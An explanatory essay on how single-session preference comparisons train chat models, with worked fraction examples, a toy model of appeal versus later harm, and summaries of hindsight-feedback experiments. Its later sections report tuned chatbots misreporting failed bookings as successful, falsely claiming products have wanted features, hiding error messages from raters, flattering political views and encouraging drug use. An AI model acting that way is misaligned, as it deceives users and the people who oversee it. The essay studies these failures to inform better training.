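# Single-session preference comparisons and users' long-term outcomes

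## How preference comparisons are collected and what they leave out

Developers tune chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude to be useful in conversation, partly by using human preferences. A person reads two replies to the same message and picks the better one, and training then makes replies like the chosen one more likely. People make these choices within a single turn or session, before anyone can know how a reply later affected the person who asked. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, call this narrow focus "alignment myopia". They worry that what users prefer in the moment may be a poor guide to what is good for them over time, and that models tuned on such preferences could make people more dependent on the chatbot or reduce their skills or well-being. Whether that has happened is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on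 what developers collect.

### From a choice to a tuned model

Suppose a student types "What is 2/3 + 1/4?" into a chat model. The software picks words partly at random, so the same message can produce different replies, and the developer samples two. One reply converts both fractions to twelfths and gives the answer, 11/12. The other gives a hint: thirds and quarters are pieces of different sizes, so which number do 3 and 4 both divide into? A rater reads the two and chooses. That choice is a preference comparison. Say it goes to the full answer, which is correct, complete and exactly what the student asked for. (Plenty of raters might choose the hint, and how often they do is something to find out rather than assume.)

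One choice provides little information, so the developer collects many thousands of them, across many kinds of prompt, and trains a second network, the reward model, to predict them. The reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a numerical score. Training adjusts these scores until the gap between two replies' scores roughly matches the odds that a rater would choose one over the other, a rule called the Bradley-Terry model. The chat model then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. If raters mostly preferred answers over hints, the tuned model will tend to give answers, probably even to questions about algebra or essays that no rater saw. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. "Preference tuning" covers both RLHF and newer methods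 that skip the reward model and adjust the chat model directly from the comparisons.

The classic documented case is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI built on its GPT-3 model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine replies to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts in all. Ranking produces comparisons quickly, since a ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings. In the last stage, it tuned the language model to earn higher scores from the reward model, using about 31,000 prompts and a penalty for straying too far from the starting point.

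Judged by contractors' preferences, the tuning worked very well. Contractors preferred the largest tuned model's replies to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and they preferred even the replies of a tuned model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. But these preferences were a noisy record even of immediate taste, since the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. In each round of the last stage, the program drew a prompt at random, the model produced one reply, the reward model scored it, and the round ended. The student's next question, next homework sheet and test on Friday therefore could not affect the score.

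### Who does the judging

Professional workforces produce the preference datasets behind the most popular chat models, according to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF. These raters never live with the effects of the replies they choose, and they know little about the people who will. The InstructGPT contractors could not see the context in which anyone would read a reply, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that a contractor's reading of a prompt could differ from what its sender meant. The fractions question might come from a ten-year-old with a test on Friday, a parent checking that ten-year-old's homework, or a carpenter with a board to cut, and the hint is a good reply to only one of them. Lambert's *Lecture 8* lists as an open question whether judgments that people make at work, for pay, transfer to end users at all.

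In early work at OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to mark whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but they dropped the label because it required too much speculation about how people would use the reply. They replaced it with narrower items, most of which a contractor could check by reading the reply, such as sexual or violent content, denigration of a protected group, and unsuitability for a customer assistant. The form still had an item for harmful advice, so contractors could flag a bad consequence if they foresaw one, but it had no item for whether the person would learn anything or come to rely on the model. The change was a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it meant the data captured less about a reply's later effects.

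Users also supply comparisons. ChatGPT has at times shown people two replies side by side and asked which they prefer, and the public website Arena lets visitors do the same with two competing models. Some developers train on these choices, and others use them only to decide which model is better. A user's big advantage over a paid rater is knowing what the question was for. The student knows about Friday, but is choosing at nine in the evening with five more problems to do, when the full answer is tempting. Lambert also questions whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the replies to it, because that may encourage sycophancy, meaning agreement or flattery at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

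Unlike a comparison, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates one reply with no alternative in view, so a thumbs-up for the full answer doesn't show how the user would have rated the hint. Developers can still train on these ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that used them as an additional reward. The company withdrew the update within days.

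Thumbs are therefore not comparisons, but they are collected at the same stage. Paid raters, users choosing between two replies and users clicking a thumb all give immediate feedback, meaning they rate a reply before its consequences are known. Hindsight feedback, given after the rater has seen real or simulated consequences, is rare outside research. Lambert notes that even within one conversation, collectors normally ask for a preference only on the final prompt. *Feedback by Design* (2026) likewise describes current training as learning mostly from coarse signals about single turns. In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) point out that reinforcement learning developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences change with experience. A student who was glad to get the answer on Monday may wish by Friday that they had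 been given the hint, but the dataset still records Monday's choice.

### Why developers do not wait

Cost and timing make it hard for developers to wait for long-term outcomes. Lambert describes a smaller contract for preference data as costing around $500,000. A typical contract might run six weeks, with weekly deliveries and much of the early data discarded. The data also works best when the replies come from a recent version of the model in training. A developer who waited for the results of an end-of-term fractions exam would probably get excellent judgments, but about a model it had already replaced.

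Even with the exam result, the developer would struggle to tell which reply helped, because the student may have had several hundred by then, along with lessons, friends and a textbook. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit-assignment problem. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that it pushes training toward whatever signal is plentiful, such as immediate approval. In their example, someone keeps asking a chatbot about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. The reply "They're probably just busy" is fine on any given evening, but repeated for weeks it can put off an honest look at the situation, and no single comparison would penalise it. If harm builds up across many replies that are each unobjectionable, better raters would not fix it.

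Anderson and colleagues think immediate preferences are a reasonable target for summarising, coding and looking things up, but they ask for an optional mode that aims at long-term wellbeing when people seek guidance about their lives. They take seriously the objections that such a mode could feel preachy, that tracking people's lives to train it would be noisy and intrusive, and that somebody has to decide what counts as good for the user. The fractions problem is hard to place in either category because it looks like a task with a checkable answer, but a student does it mostly to learn how.

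### Written principles and feedback from models

Human comparisons are now one influence among several, which makes it harder to attribute a current assistant's behaviour to them. In 2025 OpenAI described tuning with many reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with a written specification of good behaviour, and liked by users. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company trains its models to follow this specification and tests them against it. The document includes a commitment to optimise for user benefit rather than revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

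Anthropic explained in January 2026 that its Claude models use a long document, which it calls a constitution, to generate training data, including rankings of possible replies. A model therefore does some of the judging that a human rater would otherwise do. Anthropic still uses human signals too. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, lists preference data from reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and states that chats may enter training when users report feedback through the thumbs buttons. The weight given to each source is not public, and Lambert says the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

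Written principles change what the judge looks for but don't solve the timing problem. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Claude to give weight to the user's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and treats reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. By that standard, a model ranking the two fractions replies should favour the hint for a student who wants to learn and the answer for the carpenter. But even if a developer instructs the judge to think about Friday's test, the judge, whether a person or a model, ranks the replies before the test and has to guess the result. Denton and colleagues make the same complaint about principle-based training in general,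 that it mostly looks at isolated outputs.

Some automatic methods might favor full solutions over hints. Lambert describes how developers can build comparisons in mathematics without a rater, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one. A hint has no final answer to check, so it would presumably not count as a correct solution, even if it helped the student.

### The outcomes at stake

A long-term outcome here means a change in the user that appears over weeks or longer. Four such outcomes recur in the research.

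| Outcome | Meaning | Usual measure | In the fractions case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Needing or craving the chatbot, with distress when it is unavailable | Questionnaires about craving, distress and loss of control | The student panics over homework during an outage |
| Skill loss | Worse unaided performance after a period of assisted work, or failure to acquire the skill at all | Tests without the chatbot | The student cannot add fractions on Friday |
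| Habit | Turning to the chatbot by default, often without really deciding to | Return rates: how many users come back, and how often | The student opens the chat before reading the problem through |
| Wellbeing | How well the person's life is going, beyond the mood of the moment | Validated scales, given more than once | The student is more or less content by the summer |

Any of these can occur without the others. A student might use the chatbot every day out of habit but feel no distress without it and still add fractions well. All four also differ from overreliance, which means accepting a model's answer or handing it a task when one's own judgment or effort would have worked better. Overreliance can happen in a single session. It may lead to skill loss if it continues long enough, but an experiment in which people accept a wrong answer does not show that they lost any skill.

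Return rates are probably the weakest of these measures of whether a user is better off. A student who comes back daily may be learning a lot or may be stuck. Developers of recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on social media and video sites, moved from counting clicks to predicting long-term retention. Denton and colleagues argue that this change often failed to address problems such as addiction and sometimes made them worse. For wellbeing, Anderson and colleagues suggest using established questionnaires, with follow-ups days or weeks after a conversation. Their suggestions include the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks for a person's overall verdict on their life, and the PERMA Profiler, which covers several components of flourishing. Scores on these questionnaires also change for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so a study needs a comparison group to provide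 much evidence about cause.

### What the evidence has to settle

Immediate judgments may carry information about later effects. A rater who used to teach may choose a hint because she expects it to help the user later, and a reward model trained on many such choices would reflect that expectation. If raters choose based on completeness and tone, their comparisons might carry no information about later effects, or might favor the response that helps less in the long run.

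Knowing whether preference judgments carry information about later effects is not enough to tell whether optimising for those judgments makes the effects worse. If raters' choices are unrelated to users' learning, tuning a model on them might leave learning roughly unchanged. Even if the replies people prefer are better for them on average, hard optimisation could still make later effects worse by exaggerating other traits that raters like. Lambert lists length and over-agreement among the biases that pass from preference data into models.

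Both questions concern preference tuning, which is narrower than chatbot use. If students who have a chatbot later do worse than students who don't, the effect comes from having a chatbot, and a model never trained on preference comparisons might produce it too if it gave out answers. To link the harm to tuning, researchers have to compare models that developers tuned differently, or show that the replies people prefer are the ones that leave them worse off. Denton and colleagues hold that tuning for immediate satisfaction can enable or exacerbate the harms they describe, but they do not present it as the only cause.

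## What a comparison can tell a reward model about later effects

Whether raters' choices carry information about later effects depends partly on the arithmetic that turns choices into scores. The Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a score, r, and sets the chance that a rater picks reply A over reply B at

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 0.5, and a large gap gives nearly 1. Suppose the full answer to the fractions question scores 1.2 and the hint scores 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that about 69% of raters will pick the full answer. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's choice. Here the loss is 0.37 if the rater picked the full answer and 1.17 if the rater picked the hint. Training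 adjusts the scores to lower the average loss.

### What cancels

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Suppose the student already depends on the chatbot and is glad of any reply, which raises both scores by 0.7, to 1.9 and 1.1. The gap is still 0.8, so the prediction is still 69%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives this rule for a single constant added to every score. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves a slightly stronger version, in which the added amount can vary from prompt to prompt. The amount still cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, because both replies answer the same prompt.

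A comparison cannot measure much of what matters to the student, because it is the same whichever reply wins. This includes the test on Friday, the months of homework already done with the chatbot, and the decision to ask a chatbot in the first place. If asking means the student gets less practice, that loss is common to both replies, so comparing them cannot reveal it. Preference data therefore provide no signal for or against the habit of asking, except through features that one reply has and the other lacks, such as a closing offer to do the next problem too.

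Long-term effects do not always cancel out of preference tuning. The answer and the hint may leave the student with different skills on Friday, and that difference could enter the scores just as a difference in tone does. However, the rater chooses on Monday and so cannot observe it. Even the student's existing dependence cancels only insofar as it adds the same amount to both replies. If a full answer sets a dependent student back more than it would another student, the extra setback applies only to that reply and remains in the difference between the two.

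### Differences that raters miss or predict

Raters can't detect some differences in how answers affect users later. Suppose two full answers to the fractions question are both correct and equally long. One converts to twelfths, and the other uses a cross-multiplying shortcut that works for two fractions but is awkward for three. A rater who has never taught mathematics may have no reason to prefer either and pick at random, even if students who learn the shortcut do worse on the test. The labels would then not reflect the difference in test results, which could be large.

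Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model this situation mathematically. A rater sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses according to the expected value under that belief. For example, if an assistant installing software can hide error messages, a rater who takes a clean screen as a good sign will favour the run in which the assistant hid the errors. Lang and colleagues prove that, when what the rater sees follows deterministically from what happened, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons leads to the behaviour that looks best to the rater. This may differ from the behaviour that is best, and collecting more of the same comparisons would not fix that. In their model the hidden facts already exist when the rater chooses, whereas Friday's test result does not, but the argument still applies if the later outcome is treated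 as the hidden part.

In other cases the rater does make a prediction, and it affects the label whether or not it is right. Suppose the scores of 1.2 for the answer and 0.4 for the hint reflect only their appeal, and a rater who used to teach thinks the hint's benefit on Friday is worth another 1.0. The hint now scores 1.4 for her, and her chance of picking the answer falls from 69% to 45%. Her chance would fall just as much if she were wrong and this student, stuck at nine in the evening, would have learned more from a worked example. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call such an expectation foresight value, and they worry in particular that the reply itself can inflate it.

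A reward model cannot separate these cases from one label. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that a binary choice conveys only the direction of a preference, not its strength. A rater who finds the hint slightly tidier therefore produces the same data as one who thinks it will rescue the student's grade. If many people judged the same pair, the split in their choices would at least indicate the size of the gap between the replies. But Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that preference datasets typically compare each reply only once. They contrast this with a public leaderboard on which 130 chat models played an average of more than 26,000 matches each. The reward model therefore has to infer the size of the gap from similar texts elsewhere in the data.

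Even a well-estimated gap does not measure benefit. In Sun and colleagues' account, the randomness in labels comes from raters' individual biases, and the size of a gap is relative to those biases. If nearly every rater finds the full answer a little more satisfying, the fitted gap will be large, even if the choice matters little to the student or the other answer would help the student more.

Which pairs the developer collects also matters. A rater who judges hints very well adds little if the dataset rarely pairs a hint with a full answer. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example in which raters compare one pair of options many times and another pair only once. About a quarter of the time, the single comparison favors the option with the lower true value, and choosing by the fitted reward can then lead to an option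 well short of the best one. A chat model's default replies may well be mostly full answers. Most comparisons would then be between two full answers, and whatever full answers have in common would cancel out.

### When indifference turns into harm

If raters completely ignore later effects, tuning a model on their choices harms users only when what raters like is linked to later harm.

A toy model shows how strong the link has to be. In it, v is a reply's visible appeal and h is the later harm it does, both measured in standard deviations from the average reply that the chat model would give to this prompt. The two jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with correlation rho, and raters choose by v alone. The tuning step is best-of-N sampling, in which the chat model writes N replies and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model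 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies this method alongside reinforcement learning. A larger N means stronger optimisation.

The largest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-16 raises appeal by that much on average. Replies with appeal v have an average harm of rho times v, so best-of-16 changes average harm by 1.77 times rho.

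When rho is 0, harm doesn't change, which might happen if raters mostly respond to clean layout and a friendly opening. When rho is +0.5, harm rises by 0.88 standard deviations, as it might if raters like finished work and finished work displaces practice. When rho is −0.5, harm falls by 0.88 standard deviations, perhaps because raters like clear explanations and students learn from them. In that case, raters would help the student pass Friday's test even if they never considered it.

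Whether the user loses overall depends on how much the harm matters. Let the reply's value to the user be v − c × h, where c is how many standard deviations of appeal are needed to offset one standard deviation of harm. Best-of-16 then changes the value by 1.77 × (1 − c × rho).

| rho | Change in appeal | Change in later harm | Change in value, c = 1 | Change in value, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
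| −0.5 | +1.77 | −0.88 | +2.65 | +4.41 |
| 0 | +1.77 | 0 | +1.77 | +1.77 |
| +0.5 | +1.77 | +0.88 | +0.88 | −0.88 |

The user is worse off overall only when c × rho exceeds 1. This condition is fairly demanding. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so c must be above 1, and at a correlation of 0.5 it must be above 2. But later harm increases whenever rho is positive, so a trial could correctly find that preference tuning makes students lose some skill even though they benefit overall. Best-of-1,000 raises appeal by 3.24 instead of 1.77 and scales every other change in the table by the same factor, so optimising harder does not change the sign of any effect.

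Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, derive a general version. They take a goal and a proxy that differs from it by some discrepancy, let the goal and the discrepancy be correlated normal variables, and calculate how the goal moves as one selects for ever higher values of the proxy. With appeal as the proxy and v − c × h as the goal, their formula gives the same slope, 1 − c × rho. (They state it for goals that vary more than the discrepancy does, but for normal variables the slope doesn't depend on that condition.)

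Several assumptions of the toy model could fail. It counts all appeal as a benefit to the user. If part of the appeal is flattery with no benefit, the user becomes worse off at a lower value of c × rho. The toy model also assumes that the reward model reproduces raters' taste perfectly. This assumption matters less, because errors unrelated to later harm shrink the gain in appeal and the change in harm by the same proportion, so the break-even point stays the same.

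The bell curve is harder to judge, but some recent evidence favours it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters, sampled 600 replies to each of 1,000 prompts, and trained much smaller reward models on up to 300,000 comparisons. They then optimised against the small models and checked the results with the large one. The gains closely followed a formula derived for picking among independent normal draws using noisy comparisons (R² of 97% to 99%). This supports the part of the toy model about appeal, but the experiment did not measure later effects, so it provides no estimate of rho.

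Gao and colleagues had earlier run a similar experiment with a smaller stand-in for the raters. As optimisation got stronger, the stand-in's score first rose and then fell. Independent normal noise cannot produce a fall, as they point out, so either the errors had a different distribution or something else caused it. Majka and El-Mhamdi show one way it can happen, using an example in which the discrepancy has a heavy tail (extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve) and its largest values tend to come with low values of the goal. Selecting hard on the proxy then drives the goal towards its minimum. For chat models, this would mean that a correlation measured among ordinary replies could be a poor guide to the most appealing reply out of thousands. The toy model is probably decent for mild optimisation but much less trustworthy for heavy optimisation.

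Studies of preference tuning can provide evidence about the sign and size of rho. An experiment that records both which reply people prefer and which reply leaves them better off measures rho fairly directly. A trial that gives people differently tuned models measures rho combined with the strength of the tuning and the size of the effects. A trial that compares having a chatbot with having none provides little evidence about rho, because the harm or benefit of having a chatbot at all is the same for both replies in every comparison.

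The relevant correlation is across the possible replies to one person's prompt, because tuning selects among those replies. Survey data can mislead here because they often show correlations across users instead. If lonely people rate chatbots more highly than other people do, ratings and loneliness will be correlated across users, but the reply a particular lonely user prefers might still be the one that helps them most. There is also no reason to expect rho to be the same for every outcome. It could be positive for a student's skill and negative for the same student's wellbeing.

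### Small effects over many replies

The harm of 0.88 standard deviations is relative to the spread among replies to one prompt, and one reply to one homework question rarely changes a student much. If a reply that is one standard deviation more harmful lowers a student's unaided mathematics performance by a thousandth of the spread between students, then best-of-16 with rho at 0.5 lowers it by about 0.0009 of that spread per reply. No rater would notice an effect this small, and an experiment on a single reply would need about 20 million students in each of two groups for the customary 80% chance of detecting it.

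If the student reads ten such replies on each of 200 school days and the effects add up, the 2,000 replies lower the student's outcome by 1.8 standard deviations, enough to take an average student to near the bottom of the class. Even with rho at 0.05, the total would be 0.18 standard deviations, which a trial with about 500 students in each group could detect. Random variation between replies mostly averages out over that many, so a small but consistent bias affects the total more than an occasional terrible reply does. The same reasoning applies to the example from Anderson and colleagues, in which "They're probably just busy" is harmless on any one evening.

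But effects may not add up this way. If lessons and other practice undo 5% of the accumulated effect each day, the total is about 0.18 instead of 1.8, and if they undo half of it each day, the total never exceeds 0.02. Effects can also saturate, because a student who has stopped attempting problems alone has no more practice to lose. They may also compound, if each loss of skill makes the next full answer more tempting. The single comparison doesn't help to decide among these possibilities, which lead to very different totals. Accumulation explains how a real harm could go unnoticed by every rater and undetected in every one-session experiment, but it isn't evidence that the harm exists, and a small benefit would accumulate in the same way.

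### What raters and pretraining could add

Developers can tell raters to weigh later effects, and the toy model gives a sense of how well that might work. Suppose raters subtract their prediction of later harm from appeal, weighting the two equally, and rho stays at 0.5. If their predictions have a correlation of 0.5 with the real harm, harm doesn't rise at all, and the gain in appeal drops from 1.77 to about 1.08. If the correlation is only 0.2, harm still rises by 0.39, less than half of the original 0.88. So the instruction is worth giving even if raters aren't very good at predicting later harm.

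It is unclear how well raters can predict later effects. OpenAI's contractors found a much simpler question about potential harm too speculative to label consistently. Lambert notes that labs normally do not publish their instructions to raters, and that outsiders cannot check whether a trained model reflects those instructions. Lambert also lists as an open question whether raters follow instructions or their own values. Developers could instead correct for what raters cannot see when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues show that, if the developer knows what raters believe about what they cannot see, this sometimes recovers the true values up to a constant, but that in other realistic cases no amount of feedback resolves the ambiguity.

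A reward model might also learn about later effects from pretraining, the earlier stage of training on vast amounts of text. Reward models usually start out as language models whose training text included plenty about teaching, so they could in principle score hints well without any rater's help. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show that reward models do keep something from this stage. They trained reward models from two families of language model, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, on identical preference data with identical settings. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma-based ones to words about love and relationships.

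More preference data narrowed the difference, and with around 100,000 pairs it largely disappeared for those two families. Reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that much data. This makes it quite plausible that a reward model's scores reflect more than its comparisons contain. However, Christian and colleagues found a leaning in one-word answers, which doesn't show that a reward model can predict whether a hint will help someone later. An inherited leaning could also favour complete, confident answers, since the internet has plenty of them. The direct test would be to take pairs of replies whose later effects an experiment has already measured and see which ones the reward model scores higher.

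### When people would choose convenience anyway

A different objection is that preferred replies may leave people less skilled, but that this is not a problem. The carpenter with a board to cut wants 11/12 and doesn't want to get better at fractions. Many adults use calculators instead of doing long division by hand and would make the same choice again. In the toy model, such people have a small c, perhaps zero, so a reply that weakens a skill they don't want is still a good reply. Treating every loss of unaided ability as a harm would impose a teacher's priorities on people who don't share them.

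This seems right for much everyday use, and it means that a measured drop in skill does not by itself show that tuning failed the user. But choosing the quicker reply isn't always a considered preference for convenience. Lambert cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued that choice differs from preference, and Albert Hirschman, who observed that people have preferences about their own preferences. The student at nine in the evening may want the answer and also want to be someone who works problems through, but a single comparison records only the wish for the answer. When a paid rater makes the choice, the convenience is the rater's rather than the user's.

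Preferences also drift, so c may change with use. After a year of full answers, the student might sincerely report that doing fractions unaided no longer matters. That could be a sensible adjustment to a world with chatbots, or a consequence of no longer being able to do fractions unaided. The objection is weakest for dependence, because hardly anyone would choose to crave a chatbot or feel distress when it is down. For skill, a researcher could test the objection by telling some students, before they choose, how much each kind of reply has affected earlier students' unaided scores. If they still picked the full answer as often as before, and stood by that choice after the exam, the case for overriding them would be weak.

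## Training experiments with immediate and later feedback

Researchers can study the effect of preference tuning by tuning two copies of a model the same way, one on immediate feedback and one on hindsight feedback, and comparing how well they serve users. Any difference then comes from the feedback. The cleanest experiment of this kind is *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), by Liang and colleagues.

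### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and asks a shop's chatbot which of three sets has it. The chatbot has the full specifications and the customer doesn't. Let s stand for the facts about the sets, and z for the customer's state of mind after the conversation, including what the customer now believes about them. EU(s, z) is the utility the customer can expect from then on, if the facts are s and the customer acts as a person in state z would. Liang and colleagues define two ways to value the conversation:

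- Foresight value is the average of EU(s, z) over facts drawn from b(s | z), the customer's own beliefs.
- Hindsight value is the average of EU(s, z) over facts drawn from P(s), the estimate of a separate "world model".

In both formulas, the customer's beliefs determine what the customer buys. Foresight value also uses those beliefs to value the purchase, so a reply can score well just by making the customer too hopeful. Hindsight value uses the world model's estimate instead. That estimate may be wrong, but as long as it doesn't depend on the conversation, a misleading reply can't bias it in the chatbot's favour.

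In this example, none of the three sets has 8K. A suitable purchase is worth 1, an unsuitable one −1 and no purchase 0. After an honest reply the customer buys nothing, so the foresight and hindsight values are both 0. The foresight value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 for a false reply that makes the customer 90% sure the cheapest set has 8K. If the world model is accurate, the false reply's hindsight value is −1. A judge who rates by foresight value will pick the false reply, and tuning will make such replies more common.

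### Satisfied customers with the wrong television

Liang and colleagues built three settings in which a chatbot has information that the customer can't see. It gives advice on shopping, restaurants or online courses. Each conversation concerns three options, each with a price and eight features that may be present, absent or unspecified. The customer has one absolute requirement and in some versions also wants a low price. Buying nothing scores 0 and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers the score, but by much less than buying the wrong thing.

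The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, small open models from Meta. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customers and judged the service. For each setting, it compared 11,000 pairs of conversations with the chatbots of two shops and picked the more satisfactory service in each pair. In the immediate condition, it judged from the conversations alone. Under "partial hindsight" it was first told whether the item it had bought met the requirement, and under "oracle hindsight" it was told everything. Liang and colleagues then tuned the chatbots either with a reward model and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO, or directly from the comparisons with a method called DPO.

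In one test conversation, the simulated customer needed 8K resolution and wanted the cheapest set that had it. Sets A ($1,860) and C ($1,438) had 8K, and set B ($1,010) had no resolution listed. The chatbot tuned on immediate feedback correctly named A and C as having 8K, but then recommended B as the most affordable set with 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot tuned on hindsight feedback recommended C. Buying C scores 1, buying A would score 0.77, and buying B scores −1 if it turns out to lack 8K.

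On average, PPO on immediate feedback raised the satisfaction of Llama-2-7B's simulated customers to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while their utility fell throughout training and ended at −0.71. Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so at least 71% of these customers must have made one. With partial hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but utility was +0.18. With DPO, utility was −0.51 with immediate feedback and +0.18 with hindsight. In the restaurant and course settings, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and hindsight feedback improved utility.

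The human study matters because real people might be less gullible than simulated customers. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 people online and gave each a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a chatbot to consult. Half used a Llama-3-8B model tuned on immediate feedback, and half used one tuned on partial hindsight. Participants rated the service, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and rated the service again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

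| Measure | Tuned on immediate feedback | Tuned on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first row may be the most useful for understanding what a developer can learn from immediate judgments. People rated the two chatbots almost equally before learning the outcome, so a developer could not have used their ratings to detect that one chatbot was much worse for them. They also did not prefer the worse chatbot, although the simulated results might suggest that they would. Ratings had no detectable correlation with utility among users of the chatbot tuned on immediate feedback, but they did correlate with utility among users of the other chatbot.

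The human study had no group using the original, untuned Llama, so on its own it shows that hindsight feedback worked better than immediate feedback, but not that immediate feedback made the model worse. A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), largely fills this gap. It measured how often the chatbots claimed that the cheapest item had the feature the customer wanted. When the specifications didn't mention the feature, Llama-3-8B made the claim 21% of the time before tuning on immediate feedback and 85% of the time after. When the specifications showed that the item lacked the feature, the rate rose from 12% to 68%. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions about the products stayed much closer to the specifications than its sales talk did, so the change in its claims wasn't simply due to a loss of product information.

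The training also modestly affected performance on other tasks. After tuning on shopping alone, the immediate-feedback version of Llama-3-8B scored 0.50 on a test of spotting made-up answers, compared with 0.57 for the original model and 0.58 for the hindsight version.

### What hindsight simulation can and cannot reach

Partial hindsight also has a limitation, because feedback given after an outcome still depends on which outcomes the judge sees. In a failure case that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot tuned on partial hindsight presented the $950 one as the only match, and the customer bought it. The customer later learned that the racks were adjustable but never learned about the cheaper dishwasher.

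The settings also make the conflict between pleasing and helping nearly as strong as it could be. The chatbot knows a fact, the customer can't check it, and good news is always more welcome than bad news. In the toy model's terms, rho is strongly positive by construction. Many conversations aren't like this. Someone who asks for code and runs it straight away has hindsight within a minute. The human study also had little at stake, because participants spent about five minutes on it, received $1.10, and were only pretending to want 8K.

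Liang and colleagues prove that a judge who sees enough steps of the future can come arbitrarily close to one who sees all of it. The error shrinks in proportion to γ^(N+1), where N is the number of steps seen and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. This is more reassuring for purchases than for habits. If a step is a day and each day counts 1% less than the last, everything after the first month still carries about 73% of the total weight.

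Simulating outcomes has a more basic difficulty when the outcome is a change in the user. A television's resolution is fixed before the conversation starts, so the world model doesn't need to take the chatbot's reply into account. Even a weak world model did fairly well, with utility of +0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated the outcomes for its own tuning. But in the fractions case, the outcome is the student's skill on Friday, which the reply itself affects. A simulator has to use the reply to predict that skill. This probably brings back the problem that hindsight was meant to solve, because a reply could score well by looking instructive.

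### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

In an early and much-cited experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users rather than preference comparisons. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, they rated it, and training made the well-rated replies more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. The conversations lasted one or two turns.

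Williams and colleagues chose four settings where they expected problems. In therapy-like conversations, users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again, and rewarded encouragement. In a booking setting, users couldn't see that the chatbot's booking tool had failed, and they gave poor ratings to replies that mentioned the failure. In an advice setting, users were unsure whether to try something risky for the first time, and those who tried it enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly. In the fourth setting, users asked political questions and liked replies that agreed with them.

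Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use, reporting failed bookings as successful, leaving out the downsides of risky choices and agreeing with extreme views. The safety-trained model it started from did very little of this. The same shift appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including a larger one with 27 billion parameters.

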